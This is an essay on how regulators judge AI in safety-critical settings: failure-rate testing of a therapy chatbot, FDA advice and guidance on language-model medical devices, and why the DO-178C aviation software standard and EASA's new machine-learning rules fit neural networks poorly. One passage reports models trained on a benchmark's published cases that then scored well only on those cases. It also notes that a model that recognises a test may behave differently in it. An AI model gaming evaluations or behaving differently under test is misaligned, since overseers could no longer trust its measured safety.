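One failure can therefore be enough to reject a design if it leads testers to a systematic fault. Suppose a tester tells a therapy chatbot that she intends to kill herself tonight, and it replies with tips for sleeping better. The testers send the same message 20 times in new conversations, and the chatbot misses the danger every time. The 95% confidence interval for its failure rate on that message runs from 83% to 100%. They then try other wordings and get the same result. No reasonable ceiling on the failure rate would allow this, so the chatbot has failed a necessary condition.

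The overall failure rate could hide such a fault. If one conversation in 500 contains a plain statement of suicidal intent, a chatbot that misses all of them fails in only 0.2% of conversations because of this fault, well below a 1% ceiling. In a million conversations, it would miss 2,000. A random sample of 200 conversations has a 67% chance of containing none of these statements, so testers have to look for them deliberately and judge them separately from the average.

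If the chatbot had missed the danger in only one of the 20 repeats, the testers would again have to estimate a failure rate. The interval would run from 0.1% to 25%, so they would need many more repeats. They should also tolerate a much lower rate for this fault than for a poor tip about sleep.

A maker can also remove the failure that testers found without removing the fault. Wu and colleagues deliberately trained one model on the NOHARM cases they had published, and gave another the expert answers to those cases along with its questions. Both scored almost perfectly on the published cases but not on the 70% that the researchers had kept private. An authority should therefore retest a corrected chatbot with messages the maker hasn't seen. (Even then, a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.)

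### What the FDA's advisers wanted from a therapy chatbot

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical prescription device built on a language model. Adults with major depression who weren't in therapy would talk to it alone at home. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes advice on evidence and safeguards but gives no maximum rate of dangerous answers.

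Committee members saw a benefit in earlier and wider access to therapy, especially in rural areas. They worried that the software might invent information, show bias, change in performance over time, or miss signs of trouble that a human therapist would notice. They wanted a health professional to examine each patient first and agree on a plan in case symptoms got worse. They also discussed a button that would connect the patient to help with a single tap.

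For trials, they wanted outcomes suited to the condition and to the patients who would use the device, and an analysis that accounted for harmful events and false negatives (problems the device misses). They doubted that patients on a waiting list would make a good comparison group. This is sensible, because a device can do better than no treatment and still do worse than a therapist.

The FDA then made the imaginary device riskier. It would be sold without a prescription, then diagnose depression itself, and finally treat several conditions in people who only felt sad. The members were more comfortable with the device treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. They suggested trials might have to show that it works as well without human involvement as with it. For children and adolescents, they wanted large trials run by specialists and a design made for each age group.

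This advice would help a company plan a trial, but a reviewer couldn't use it to screen out unsafe designs without first deciding how many false negatives are too many. The meeting also left out the products most people use. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, said it would not focus on widely available generative AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

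### Products that never meet the screen

The FDA can refuse medical software only if the software is legally a device and the agency enforces the device rules for it. US law excludes from the definition of a device some clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals choose a diagnosis or treatment. On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on this software and on general wellness products.

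National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) explains that the FDA will now ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a health professional. Such software may still legally be a device, but its maker can sell it without going through review. The FDA also indicated that it would not focus its oversight on wellness products that measure bodily signs such as blood glucose.

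Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that neither document specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented both as promoting AI innovation. They also found it unusual for the agency to make such large changes without asking for public comment. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) is less critical, and argues that the FDA kept many of its existing policies and did not make a fundamental shift toward deregulation.

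Both views are reasonable, because the effect depends on the product. Software that analyses medical images directly is still a device, according to an expert quoted in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. He saw more room for software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnosis, a task well suited to a language model. A health professional then reviews the draft as a safeguard, but NOHARM gives some reason to doubt that safeguard, because an answer that omits an important test can look as complete as one that includes it.

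JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* warns that even a low-risk product can come under FDA oversight if its labelling refers to a disease or suggests that users should rely on it for clinical decisions. Two companies could therefore sell the same language model with the same failure rate, and only the one that claims its product treats depression would need the FDA's permission.

General chatbots were already outside the FDA's reach before January 2026, so the new guidance did not create this gap. MedTech Dive reports that William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University told the November committee that nearly a quarter of language-model users in one survey had used one for mental health. He added that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. The FDA's conditions for therapy devices, however strict, won't protect people who use products that makers don't have to submit to the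 agency.

### Has the FDA authorised a language-model device?

Whether the FDA has authorised any medical software built on language models depends on what counts as such software. In September 2026, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. Three months earlier, according to McGuireWoods, the company UpDoc had announced FDA clearance for what it described as the first medical software with patient-facing language models.

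UpDoc's software helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Patients talk or type to it, and it gives them instructions under a plan their doctor has set. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The FDA cleared the product in December 2025, in the same category as drug dose calculators.

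The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc doesn't mention a language model. It compares the software with an earlier insulin-dosing system, d-Nav, and describes tests of the software and of whether people can use it safely. The entry for clinical studies is "Not applicable". The spokesperson may not count UpDoc as a generative AI device because the language model doesn't make the medical decision, which would reconcile the two accounts.

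This design avoids much of the difficulty with failure rates. The algorithm always gives the same dose for the same inputs, so testers can require it to pass every test. The plan the FDA authorised for later changes to UpDoc includes this requirement. No one could require the same of the conversation. If the language model recorded a spoken blood sugar of 210 as 120, the algorithm would work correctly but calculate the dose from the wrong number. Asking the patient to confirm each reading would reduce that risk, and testers could still measure how often errors got through.

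The FDA may also have refused some language-model devices, but it doesn't publish refusals. It has granted "breakthrough" designation to a few generative AI tools, including ones that draft reports on chest X-rays, but that designation isn't permission to sell. Its pilot programme TEMPO exempts participants from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. A product much like the committee's imaginary device can therefore reach patients before it has passed a premarket screen.

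### Testing software like a trainee doctor

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. The agency accepts that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test, and suggests assessing the software's competence, somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess doctors. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages of assessment. Benchmarks would first test the software's medical knowledge, safety and communication. The maker would then confirm its performance under clinical conditions, with evidence that could range from old patient records to a randomised trial.

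The comparison with doctors has limits. An examiner who passes a student assumes that someone who answers 200 varied questions well will handle similar ones well. That assumption is less justified for language models, because every model in NOHARM did worse when the researchers changed details that should not have mattered. Software is easier to test than a student in one respect, since testers can ask it the same question a thousand times.

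The FDA also proposes to judge risk by how much the software does on its own and how serious the consequences of a wrong answer would be. That could help an authority choose x, since a 1% error rate might be tolerable in a summary that a doctor checks but far too high in software that changes a patient's medicine by itself. The discussion paper doesn't commit the agency to any approach. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments, and the FDA has yet to write its policy.

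The FDA has asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Four months earlier, it had cited the limits of such monitoring when it refused Harrison.ai's petition. The case for monitoring is stronger for software built on language models because no test before sale can cover everything users might ask. But most severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, and patients can't complain that the software left out a test if they don't know they needed it. A maker would have to send doctors a random sample of real conversations to check for omissions.

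## Neural networks under the existing aircraft software standard

The FDA can judge a diagnostic device by testing it on a few hundred patients and counting its mistakes. Aviation authorities can't judge the most critical aircraft software that way, because it must fail so rarely that no practical test could confirm the failure rate. Instead, they look mainly at how the developers wrote and checked the program. The standard they accept is DO-178C, which the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE issued in 2011. It suits programs that people write line by line, but a neural network gets its behaviour from training data. This undermines two of the standard's main conditions, because no network can meet the one on tracing and practically any network meets the one on code coverage.

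### Three billion hours without a failure

Airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if one critical system failed at exactly this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. An airliner has many critical systems, so the requirement isn't too strict. It officially excluded software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini thought this exemption was unreasonable.

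Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is

P(no failure in n hours) = e^(−λn)

If testers see no failure in n hours, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have given them less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. The highest rate they can't rule out is the one where that chance is exactly 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

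After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as three per 1,000 hours. To show a rate below one per billion hours, testers would need about 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take about 342,000 years on one unit or 342 years on a thousand units running day and night.

A failure is far more informative than a pass. A program that meets the requirement has only a one in a million chance of failing catastrophically during a 1,000-hour test. If a program does fail this way, and the testers can show that their equipment wasn't at fault, the failure is strong evidence that the program doesn't meet the requirement. The first section's single failure in 4,603 runs was much weaker evidence, because a sound system could easily have produced it.

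Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, examines several ways of shortening the test. Neither testing more copies nor fixing bugs along the way helps enough. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

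Another idea is for three teams to write the program separately and let the three versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are unrelated, two of the three will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. Nobody can test for joint failures at the low rates aviation requires. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal it. Butler and Finelli conclude that in such experiments "negative results are possible, but never positive results".

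### What the assessor believes beforehand

The calculation above uses only the test record. Bayesian statisticians start from what an assessor believed before the test and update it. Littlewood and Strigini worked out the result for an assessor with no prior view, which in effect means treating every failure rate as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is

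P = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that the program runs another 1,000 without one is therefore 50%. The chance is 99% for a ten-hour flight, but one in a million for a billion hours. To get a higher figure from the same test, an assessor must start with a strong belief that the program is good. Before the program has flown, that belief has to come largely from how it was built.

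Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone had grounds for such a strong belief. If nobody knew anything about a development method beforehand, and it has succeeded in all n projects so far, the chance that it succeeds in the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that chance is about 92%.

They quote earlier versions of the standard, from 1985 and 1992, which set no numerical error rates for software because the available methods of estimating them weren't trustworthy enough. In their summary, the authorities require a very low failure probability, can't prove it, and so adopt "some other, insufficient method of certification". They acknowledged years later that some people had called this summary a caricature.

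Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, gave evidence about the development process a clearer role. They treat it as evidence that the program has no dangerous faults at all. Let p be the probability that this is so, and let q be the chance that a faulty program fails on any one flight. Then

P(no failure in n flights) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n

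The first term doesn't shrink as n grows, because a program without faults never fails. If checking the requirements and code justifies a p of 0.99, the fleet has at least a 99% chance of flying its whole lifetime without failure, and nobody has to test for a billion hours.

Strigini and Povyakalo had shown how to predict future reliability without knowing q, by assuming its worst possible value. If p is 0.9 and the aircraft has made 1,000 flights without a failure, the chance that the next 1,000 are also free of failures is at least 97%, compared with 50% for the assessor who had no prior view. An authority could use such figures to approve a small fleet for six months, then use that fleet's record to justify a larger one. Rushby and colleagues believe software certification works this way in practice, though they had no measured values of p and proposed asking certifiers for estimates.

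This argument doesn't work for most neural networks. A network that reads signs in camera images will misread some of them, and its maker knows this from the test results. The probability that it is free of faults is close to zero, so the first term almost disappears and the authority has to rely on the test record.

More recent Bayesian work has mostly made the calculations more cautious. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes considering every prior belief that fits the evidence and reporting the most pessimistic result. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) covers test runs whose results may be correlated. If the initial evidence is weak, a cautious assessor can become less confident as failure-free runs accumulate, because a program that isn't quite good enough might also produce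 a long run without failures. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) applies the approach to driverless vehicles and to uncertainty about which kinds of failure occurred. In one example with two failures, confidence stayed at zero under the most pessimistic analysis, however many failure-free results followed.

Computers have become much faster since 1993, so testers can simulate far more hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at the earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accept that this helps. But an assessor then has to trust both the simulator and the program that decides whether each answer was right.

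### How DO-178C works

Engineers first work out what would happen if the software failed, and this sets its design assurance level. The higher the level, the more objectives the maker has to meet. Rushby and colleagues give the number of objectives for each level from A to D.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Modified condition/decision |
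| B | Hazardous | 69 | Decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No safety effect | None | None |

The level depends on what the aircraft uses the software for. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that finds and reads airport signs using a camera on the aircraft. The network is level D if it only informs the pilots, level C if it can sound a warning or apply the brakes, and level A or B if it helps steer an aircraft that taxis by itself.

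Many of the objectives concern tracing. The maker derives high-level software requirements from the requirements for the whole system, breaks those down into low-level requirements, and writes code from them. Reviewers must be able to follow the links in both directions. They may find a requirement that nobody implemented or, working back from the code, find code that is not tied to any requirement and might do something unexpected in flight.

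The FAA has traditionally reviewed such projects at up to four points: after planning, during development, during testing, and before final approval. So if the maker's plan can't meet an objective, the agency can object before anyone has written much code.

### A worked example of code coverage

The maker also measures how much of the code its tests exercise. An invented example is a rule for the spoilers, the panels that rise from the wings after landing to help slow the aircraft. They should deploy if the pilot has armed them and the wheels are either turning or bearing weight.

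Statement coverage requires the tests to run every line, and a single test in which the spoilers deploy would do that. Decision coverage also needs a test in which they stay down. Modified condition/decision coverage is stricter, because the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

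| Test | Armed | Wheels turning | Weight on wheels | Spoilers should deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | No |

Tests 1 and 4 differ only in whether the spoilers are armed, tests 1 and 3 only in whether the wheels are turning, and tests 2 and 3 only in the weight condition. The outcome changes within each pair. In general, n conditions need at least n + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2^n. Ten conditions therefore need at least 11 tests, instead of 1,024 for every combination.

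Suppose the programmer has reversed the weight sensor's signal, so that the program reads "no weight" as "weight". Tests 1 and 4 are enough for decision coverage, but both would still give the right results. Test 3 would catch the mistake, because the program would deploy the spoilers when the wheels had no weight on them and were not turning.

Complete coverage doesn't prove that the program is correct. If the programmer forgot the weight condition, the code would contain only two conditions, and tests 1, 3 and 4 would cover it fully and pass. Test 2 would expose the mistake, but a tester would think of it only by reading the requirement. This is why DO-178C requires makers to write their tests from the requirements and use coverage to look for gaps. Low coverage means either that the tests missed something or that the code does something the requirements don't call for.

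### A condition that no network can meet

A reviewer of the spoiler program can point to the line that reads the weight sensor and to the requirement behind it. This is not possible with a trained network, because its behaviour depends on its weights, often millions of numbers that a training algorithm adjusted until the answers were good enough. No single weight stands for "fog" or "stop here", and each one slightly affects the answers to many different images.

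In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) went through the standard's objectives one by one and concluded that its tracing objectives are "not achievable" for a learned model. The standard also requires tests to cover every low-level requirement, which is not achievable for the same reason if the weights are themselves the low-level requirements. The maker could instead treat the weights as a data file, like a configuration table, but it would then have to verify all the behaviour the file produces.

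*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) also cites unpredictability as a problem, claiming that DO-178C assumes the same input always gives the same output and that a neural network doesn't satisfy this. That is wrong for a network whose weights no longer change, the only kind Dmitriev and colleagues considered. Training involves chance, but the finished network can give the same answer to the same image every time. The preprint is right that no requirement specifies the weights, and this would prevent tracing even in a perfectly predictable network.

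If all 1,000 designs in the first section were neural networks, the tracing condition would reject every one, including the 300 that were acceptable. Because acceptable and unacceptable networks would fail equally often, failing wouldn't be evidence that a network is unsafe. A rejected network would have the same 30% chance of being acceptable as it had before the review.

### A condition that every network meets

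The code that runs a neural network is short. For each artificial neuron, it multiplies the inputs by the weights and adds up the results. In a common design, it then passes on the sum if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. A loop repeats these steps for each layer.

The only real decision in this code has one condition, whether the sum is positive. Almost any image will make some sums positive and others negative, so one image produces both outcomes, which is all that even modified condition/decision coverage requires for a single condition. Dmitriev and colleagues quote an earlier finding that one randomly chosen input reached 100% code coverage.

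*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that instructions determine what ordinary software does, while data determine what a learned component does. Code coverage measures whether tests have exercised the instructions, which are nearly the same in a network that reads signs well and one that reads them badly. If someone replaced every weight with a random number, the same image would still cover all the code.

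Barring ordinary programming errors, all 1,000 networks would pass, including the 700 unacceptable ones, so each would again have a 30% chance of being acceptable. The measure still has some use for checking the surrounding code, since such errors might cause a few networks to fail. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that makers would need to do more work to find unintended behaviour.

### Ways through at levels D and C

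Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements or code coverage. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore propose treating the trained network as a low-level requirement that programmers then turn into ordinary code. Nobody has to trace the weights, and by their analysis a network can meet every remaining objective. It can do so because the level D objectives don't cover what makes networks hard to check. This is reasonable for a display that helps pilots read signs, since the pilots are still looking out of the window.

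For level C, the 2023 study pairs two different networks with a monitor. One network was trained on images from the flight simulator FlightGear and the other on images from X-Plane, and different people built them in different programming languages. If the networks disagree about what a sign is, or draw boxes around it that overlap too little, the monitor marks the answer as invalid. The study argues that each network then needs to meet only level D for the whole system to meet level C.

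Separate development removes some shared mistakes, but Butler and Finelli's objection to voting programs applies here too. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one reason even independently built versions fail together is that some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose each of two networks misses 1% of signs in clear weather and 30% in fog, and there is fog 10% of the time. Each then misses 3.9% of signs overall. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same sign about 0.15% of the time. But if their misses are unrelated only within each kind of weather, both miss the same sign about 0.9% of the time, which is six times as often. The monitor can't catch these shared misses, because the networks' outputs don't disagree when both miss a sign.

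The overlap threshold is also questionable. Dmitriev and colleagues divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and accept any result above 0.32. They chose this value so that the system would give an answer at least 95% of the time. A safety threshold should be based on how many wrong answers the aircraft can tolerate, which might require a stricter monitor that gives fewer answers.

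As a partial substitute for tracing, they also tagged the images with details such as airport, weather, time of day and distance, so that a reviewer can link each data requirement to the images that meet it. A reviewer would then notice if the data set had no snow in it. But the requirements only list the values that must appear, and four well-chosen images could include them all. A reviewer also couldn't tell from the tags what the network learned from those images.

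Another approach is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s, under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed greater safety had to achieve it by other means.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

Since code coverage is too easy, researchers have looked for a measure that depends on the network itself. In 2017 the developers of a testing tool called DeepXplore proposed neuron coverage:

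neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test / all neurons

A neuron counts as activated if its output rises above a chosen threshold. Checking that tests activate every neuron is a plausible idea, because a neuron that no test has activated might behave unexpectedly in flight, much like a line of code that no test has run.

In *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether higher coverage gives better tests. They modified two existing methods for generating images that fool a network so that the images would activate more neurons. They measured how many defects the tests found, how natural the images looked, and how varied the network's answers were. In most of their experiments, raising coverage made all three worse.

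One likely reason is that neurons don't work separately. A hundred neurons have 2^100 possible on-off combinations, and a few tests could activate every neuron at least once while trying hardly any of those combinations. It may also be easier to activate a rarely used neuron with a strange image than with a realistic one, but an aircraft camera will never capture most strange images.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated and extended earlier experiments, and confirmed that tests generated to raise neuron coverage were less effective than tests from gradient-based methods, which calculate how to change an image to alter the network's output. Researchers have proposed many refinements of neuron coverage since 2017, and one of them may work better. Code coverage is uninformative for a network, but an authority that required 95% neuron coverage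 today instead could do more harm, because the target might push makers towards worse tests.

### May a standard refuse what it can't assess?

Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) report in *ML meets aerospace* that commercial aircraft had no AI components at that time, even in their entertainment systems. They attribute this to safety concerns and conclude that the current standards don't fit machine learning. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* and found no certification method for machine learning software.

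A defender of DO-178C could accept all this and still want the standard enforced. The maker has to show that its software is safe, and it hasn't done so if nobody can follow how a network reaches its answers. Flying is already very safe, and without a network to read signs, a pilot reads them. Refusing the network therefore does less harm than refusing a device for patients who have no other treatment. Luettig and colleagues classed only three of the aerospace uses they found in 70 studies as hazardous, so keeping networks out of the most critical systems would block few of the uses researchers have studied.

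Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that people were using their argument to defend the standard. These people said that the standard was right not to require makers to demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, since nobody can. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed because whether one set of practices leads to fewer accidents than another is a question about probabilities, and the industry had collected little evidence on it. They also warned that makers who only have to comply with a list of practices have little reason to find out whether those practices work.

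The defence is strong, but it only justifies refusing a network as unproven, and only if there is no other way to assess the network. Tracing is a way to show that software does what its requirements specify and nothing dangerous besides. An acceptable network must have that property, but its weights needn't be traceable. If a maker can show the property by other means, refusing its network for lack of tracing would be a false rejection. Mathematical proofs can already establish some properties of small networks, and European and American authorities are working on replacement rules.

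The same argument can't justify the coverage condition, because every network passes it. This does little harm at levels A to C for now, since the tracing condition stops the same networks. It would become dangerous if an authority waived tracing, as makers would like, and left the rest of the standard unchanged, because a maker could then meet the coverage requirement for a level A network by running it on a single photograph.

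## New European and American rules for machine learning in aircraft

Aviation authorities are writing new conditions about the data and training of neural networks, because waiving the existing conditions that don't fit these networks would leave little to check. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its conditions mainly in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 02 of a concept paper, published in March 2024. In November 2025 EASA began turning the paper into regulation with a first proposal, NPA 2025-07. The agency warns that following the paper doesn't guarantee approval, so the paper's objectives are at most necessary conditions.

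### How much the software decides

EASA sorts applications into three levels according to who decides and who acts. Level 1 software informs or advises a person, who makes and carries out every decision. Level 2 software can choose and carry out actions itself, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. The division of tasks is fixed in advance at Level 2A, while at Level 2B the person and the software can change it as they work. Level 3 software has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely (3A) or plays no part (3B).

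These levels are separate from the design assurance levels. For example, the runway-sign network would be Level 1 and assurance level C if it only warned the pilots.

### Learning assurance and the operating domain

EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned work that gives adequate confidence in a trained network. The maker must show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on data that was not used to train it. The ordinary software rules still apply to the code that runs the trained network.

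The maker first defines the conditions in which the network is meant to work, which EASA calls the operational design domain. For a camera used to detect other aircraft, these might include altitude, time of day, cloud, brightness and the blur caused by vibration. The acceptable range for one condition can depend on another. The maker must also specify how the system will detect in flight that an image is outside this domain.

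Next, the maker collects data from the whole domain. EASA suggests several ways to check for gaps, including dividing the domain into cells and counting the images in each. Counting by cell is stricter than the tagging in the runway-sign study, where each value only had to appear somewhere in the data. But the number of cells grows quickly as conditions are added. Six conditions with five ranges each make 5^6 = 15,625 cells, and ten make almost 10 million.

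An empty cell, such as low altitude in snow at dusk, is a definite gap. Filling every cell proves much less, because the maker may have left out a condition that matters. EASA accepts that nobody can list every possible background in an image, and it expects that judging completeness will usually take a lot of expert work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA for giving only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about operation into evidence about a network.

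### How much data would be enough

EASA also asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how far a network's error rate in service can differ from its error rate during development. One of the formulas it gives is

gap < √((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of training examples, d measures how complex the type of model is, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong. If d is one million and δ is 5%, guaranteeing a gap below one percentage point takes about 124 billion training examples.

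If EASA insisted on this formula, the objective would be like the tracing condition in DO-178C, and practically every large network would fail it. The agency acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks, and points makers to bounds based on test data instead. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of test examples needed:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2 × gap²) ≈ 18,400

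This number doesn't depend on the network's complexity. It is valid only if the test examples are independent of one another, resemble the images the network will receive in service, and were not used to develop the network. Even then, knowing an error rate to within one percentage point may be enough for a display that helps pilots, but not for level A software.

### A test set that fails

The objective on splitting the data is a good one to try out because some failures to meet it are easy to detect. The maker has to divide its data into one set for training, one for comparing versions during development (validation), and one for testing the result. For safety-related applications, EASA says the test set should share no data points with the other two.

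Suppose a maker films 1,000 flights and keeps 100 frames from each. It uses 800 flights for training and validation and 200 for testing, which gives 20,000 test frames. The network spots the other aircraft in 98% of frames from flights it has trained on, but in only 85% of frames from new flights. (All these figures are invented.)

A reviewer compares the files and finds that 400 of the test frames are also in the training set, because someone copied a folder twice. This is an indisputable negative, but it hardly matters, because the copies raise the measured detection rate only from 85% to about 85.3% (0.02 × 98% + 0.98 × 85%). The maker can delete the 400 copies and test the same network again. The reviewer has a reason to doubt the evidence but has learned almost nothing about whether the network is safe.

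If the maker shuffles all 100,000 frames before dividing them, no frame appears in two sets, so the test set satisfies the literal rule. But nearly every test frame has close neighbours from the same flight in the training set, showing the same aircraft against the same clouds. The measured detection rate will be about 98%, but the network will miss 15% of aircraft in service, rather than the 2% implied by the test.

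The part of the objective that is easiest to check catches the harmless mistake but not the serious one. EASA also requires makers to state how independent their data sets need to be, so a reviewer could insist at the planning stage that the maker keep all the data from each flight in the same set.

The 20,000 images from the 200 test flights provide less information than 20,000 independent images would, even when each flight's frames are kept together. If frames from one flight have a correlation of 0.5, the correction used earlier for repeated medical questions gives 20,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 400 effective images. With that many, the error rate could be estimated only to within about seven percentage points.

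EASA warns that a test set may no longer be valid if the maker retrains the network to fix problems the test exposed. The maker may then have to collect a new test set, which for an aircraft camera could mean many more flights.

### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA requires two kinds of explanation. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need recordings of what the network did and details of how it produces its results. Pilots need information they can understand and act on in time. For a traffic detector, that might mean a box drawn around the other aircraft and a warning when glare makes the camera unreliable.

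A system that recorded nothing for investigators would clearly fail. Most other cases are harder to judge, because the explanation must be "appropriate" in detail and timing, and two reviewers could disagree about that. EASA also accepts that makers may not be able to open the "black box" fully, and allows other measures to reduce the remaining risk. A weak explanation alone is therefore rarely clear grounds for rejecting a design.

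A good explanation doesn't guarantee that pilots will use the software well. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) notes that people may trust such systems too much or too little, and that keeping a human "in the loop" isn't enough.

### What the drafts leave out

Some designs are outside the scope of these objectives. Issue 02 doesn't cover Level 3 or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. It also excludes online learning, in which a network keeps changing after approval.

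A second set of limits comes from an industry standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, that a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing since 2019. Their August 2025 presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, describes the draft.

| | EASA's Issue 02 | Draft joint standard, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of training | Supervised or unsupervised | Supervised only |
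| Learning after approval | Excluded | Excluded |
| Highest assurance level in aircraft | C (D if unsupervised) | C |
| Highest software level in air traffic control | 3 (4 if unsupervised) | 2 |

(In supervised training, people or tools label the examples with the right answers. Air traffic control software has its own scale, on which 1 is the strictest level.)

EASA also won't let a maker lower the assurance level of any part inside the machine-learning component. This appears to rule out the approach proposed in the runway-sign study, where two level D networks and a monitor would together make a level C system.

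EASA says it excludes levels A and B because there is little experience with the guidance so far and because accepted ways to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives "are not yet available". SAE International and EUROCAE say their limit guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. These reasons don't establish that level B networks are dangerous. An authority that rejects a level B network on these grounds hasn't assessed how well it works or decided whether it is safe. Similarly, the FDA can find a device not substantially equivalent because it has no predicate, without reading its trial results.

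The last row of the table is another example of this. The draft standard covers an air traffic control network at level 2 but EASA's paper does not, and no property of the network explains the difference.

The joint committee's presentation describes a deployed model as either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". This omits models that are correct but that nobody yet knows how to qualify, and a scope limit may exclude such models.

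### How the limits have moved

The 2025 proposal kept the limit on autonomy. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes it as covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them, which means Levels 1 and 2. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that it covers supervised and unsupervised learning, as Issue 02 did. EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02. EASA's short summary of the proposal mentions neither assurance levels nor online learning, so it gives no sign that the limits on them changed.

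The bigger change came on 3 June 2026, when EASA released a proposed Issue 03. According to the EASA (2026) announcement, it adds reinforcement learning, Level 3 applications and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. A Level 3 design that was outside the guidance on 2 June was inside a draft of it the next day, although nobody had changed the design or tested it again. If its earlier exclusion had meant that it was unsafe, a new document could not have altered that. (Issue 03 is still a proposal, and discussing Level 3 is a long way from approving it.)

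### Should authorities refuse these designs anyway?

Authorities have good reasons to refuse machine learning at levels A and B. A level A failure can kill everyone on board, and no practical test could show that such failures are rare enough. Conventional software already does most of these jobs with a very good record. A fixed limit is also easier to defend than case-by-case judgement, where a company might persuade an authority to accept weak evidence. Starting at level C also lets authorities learn from mistakes that are less likely to be fatal.

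EASA promises to revisit its limits once people have more experience with the technology. But a clean record at level C would be far too short to justify level A, so level A will require other kinds of evidence.

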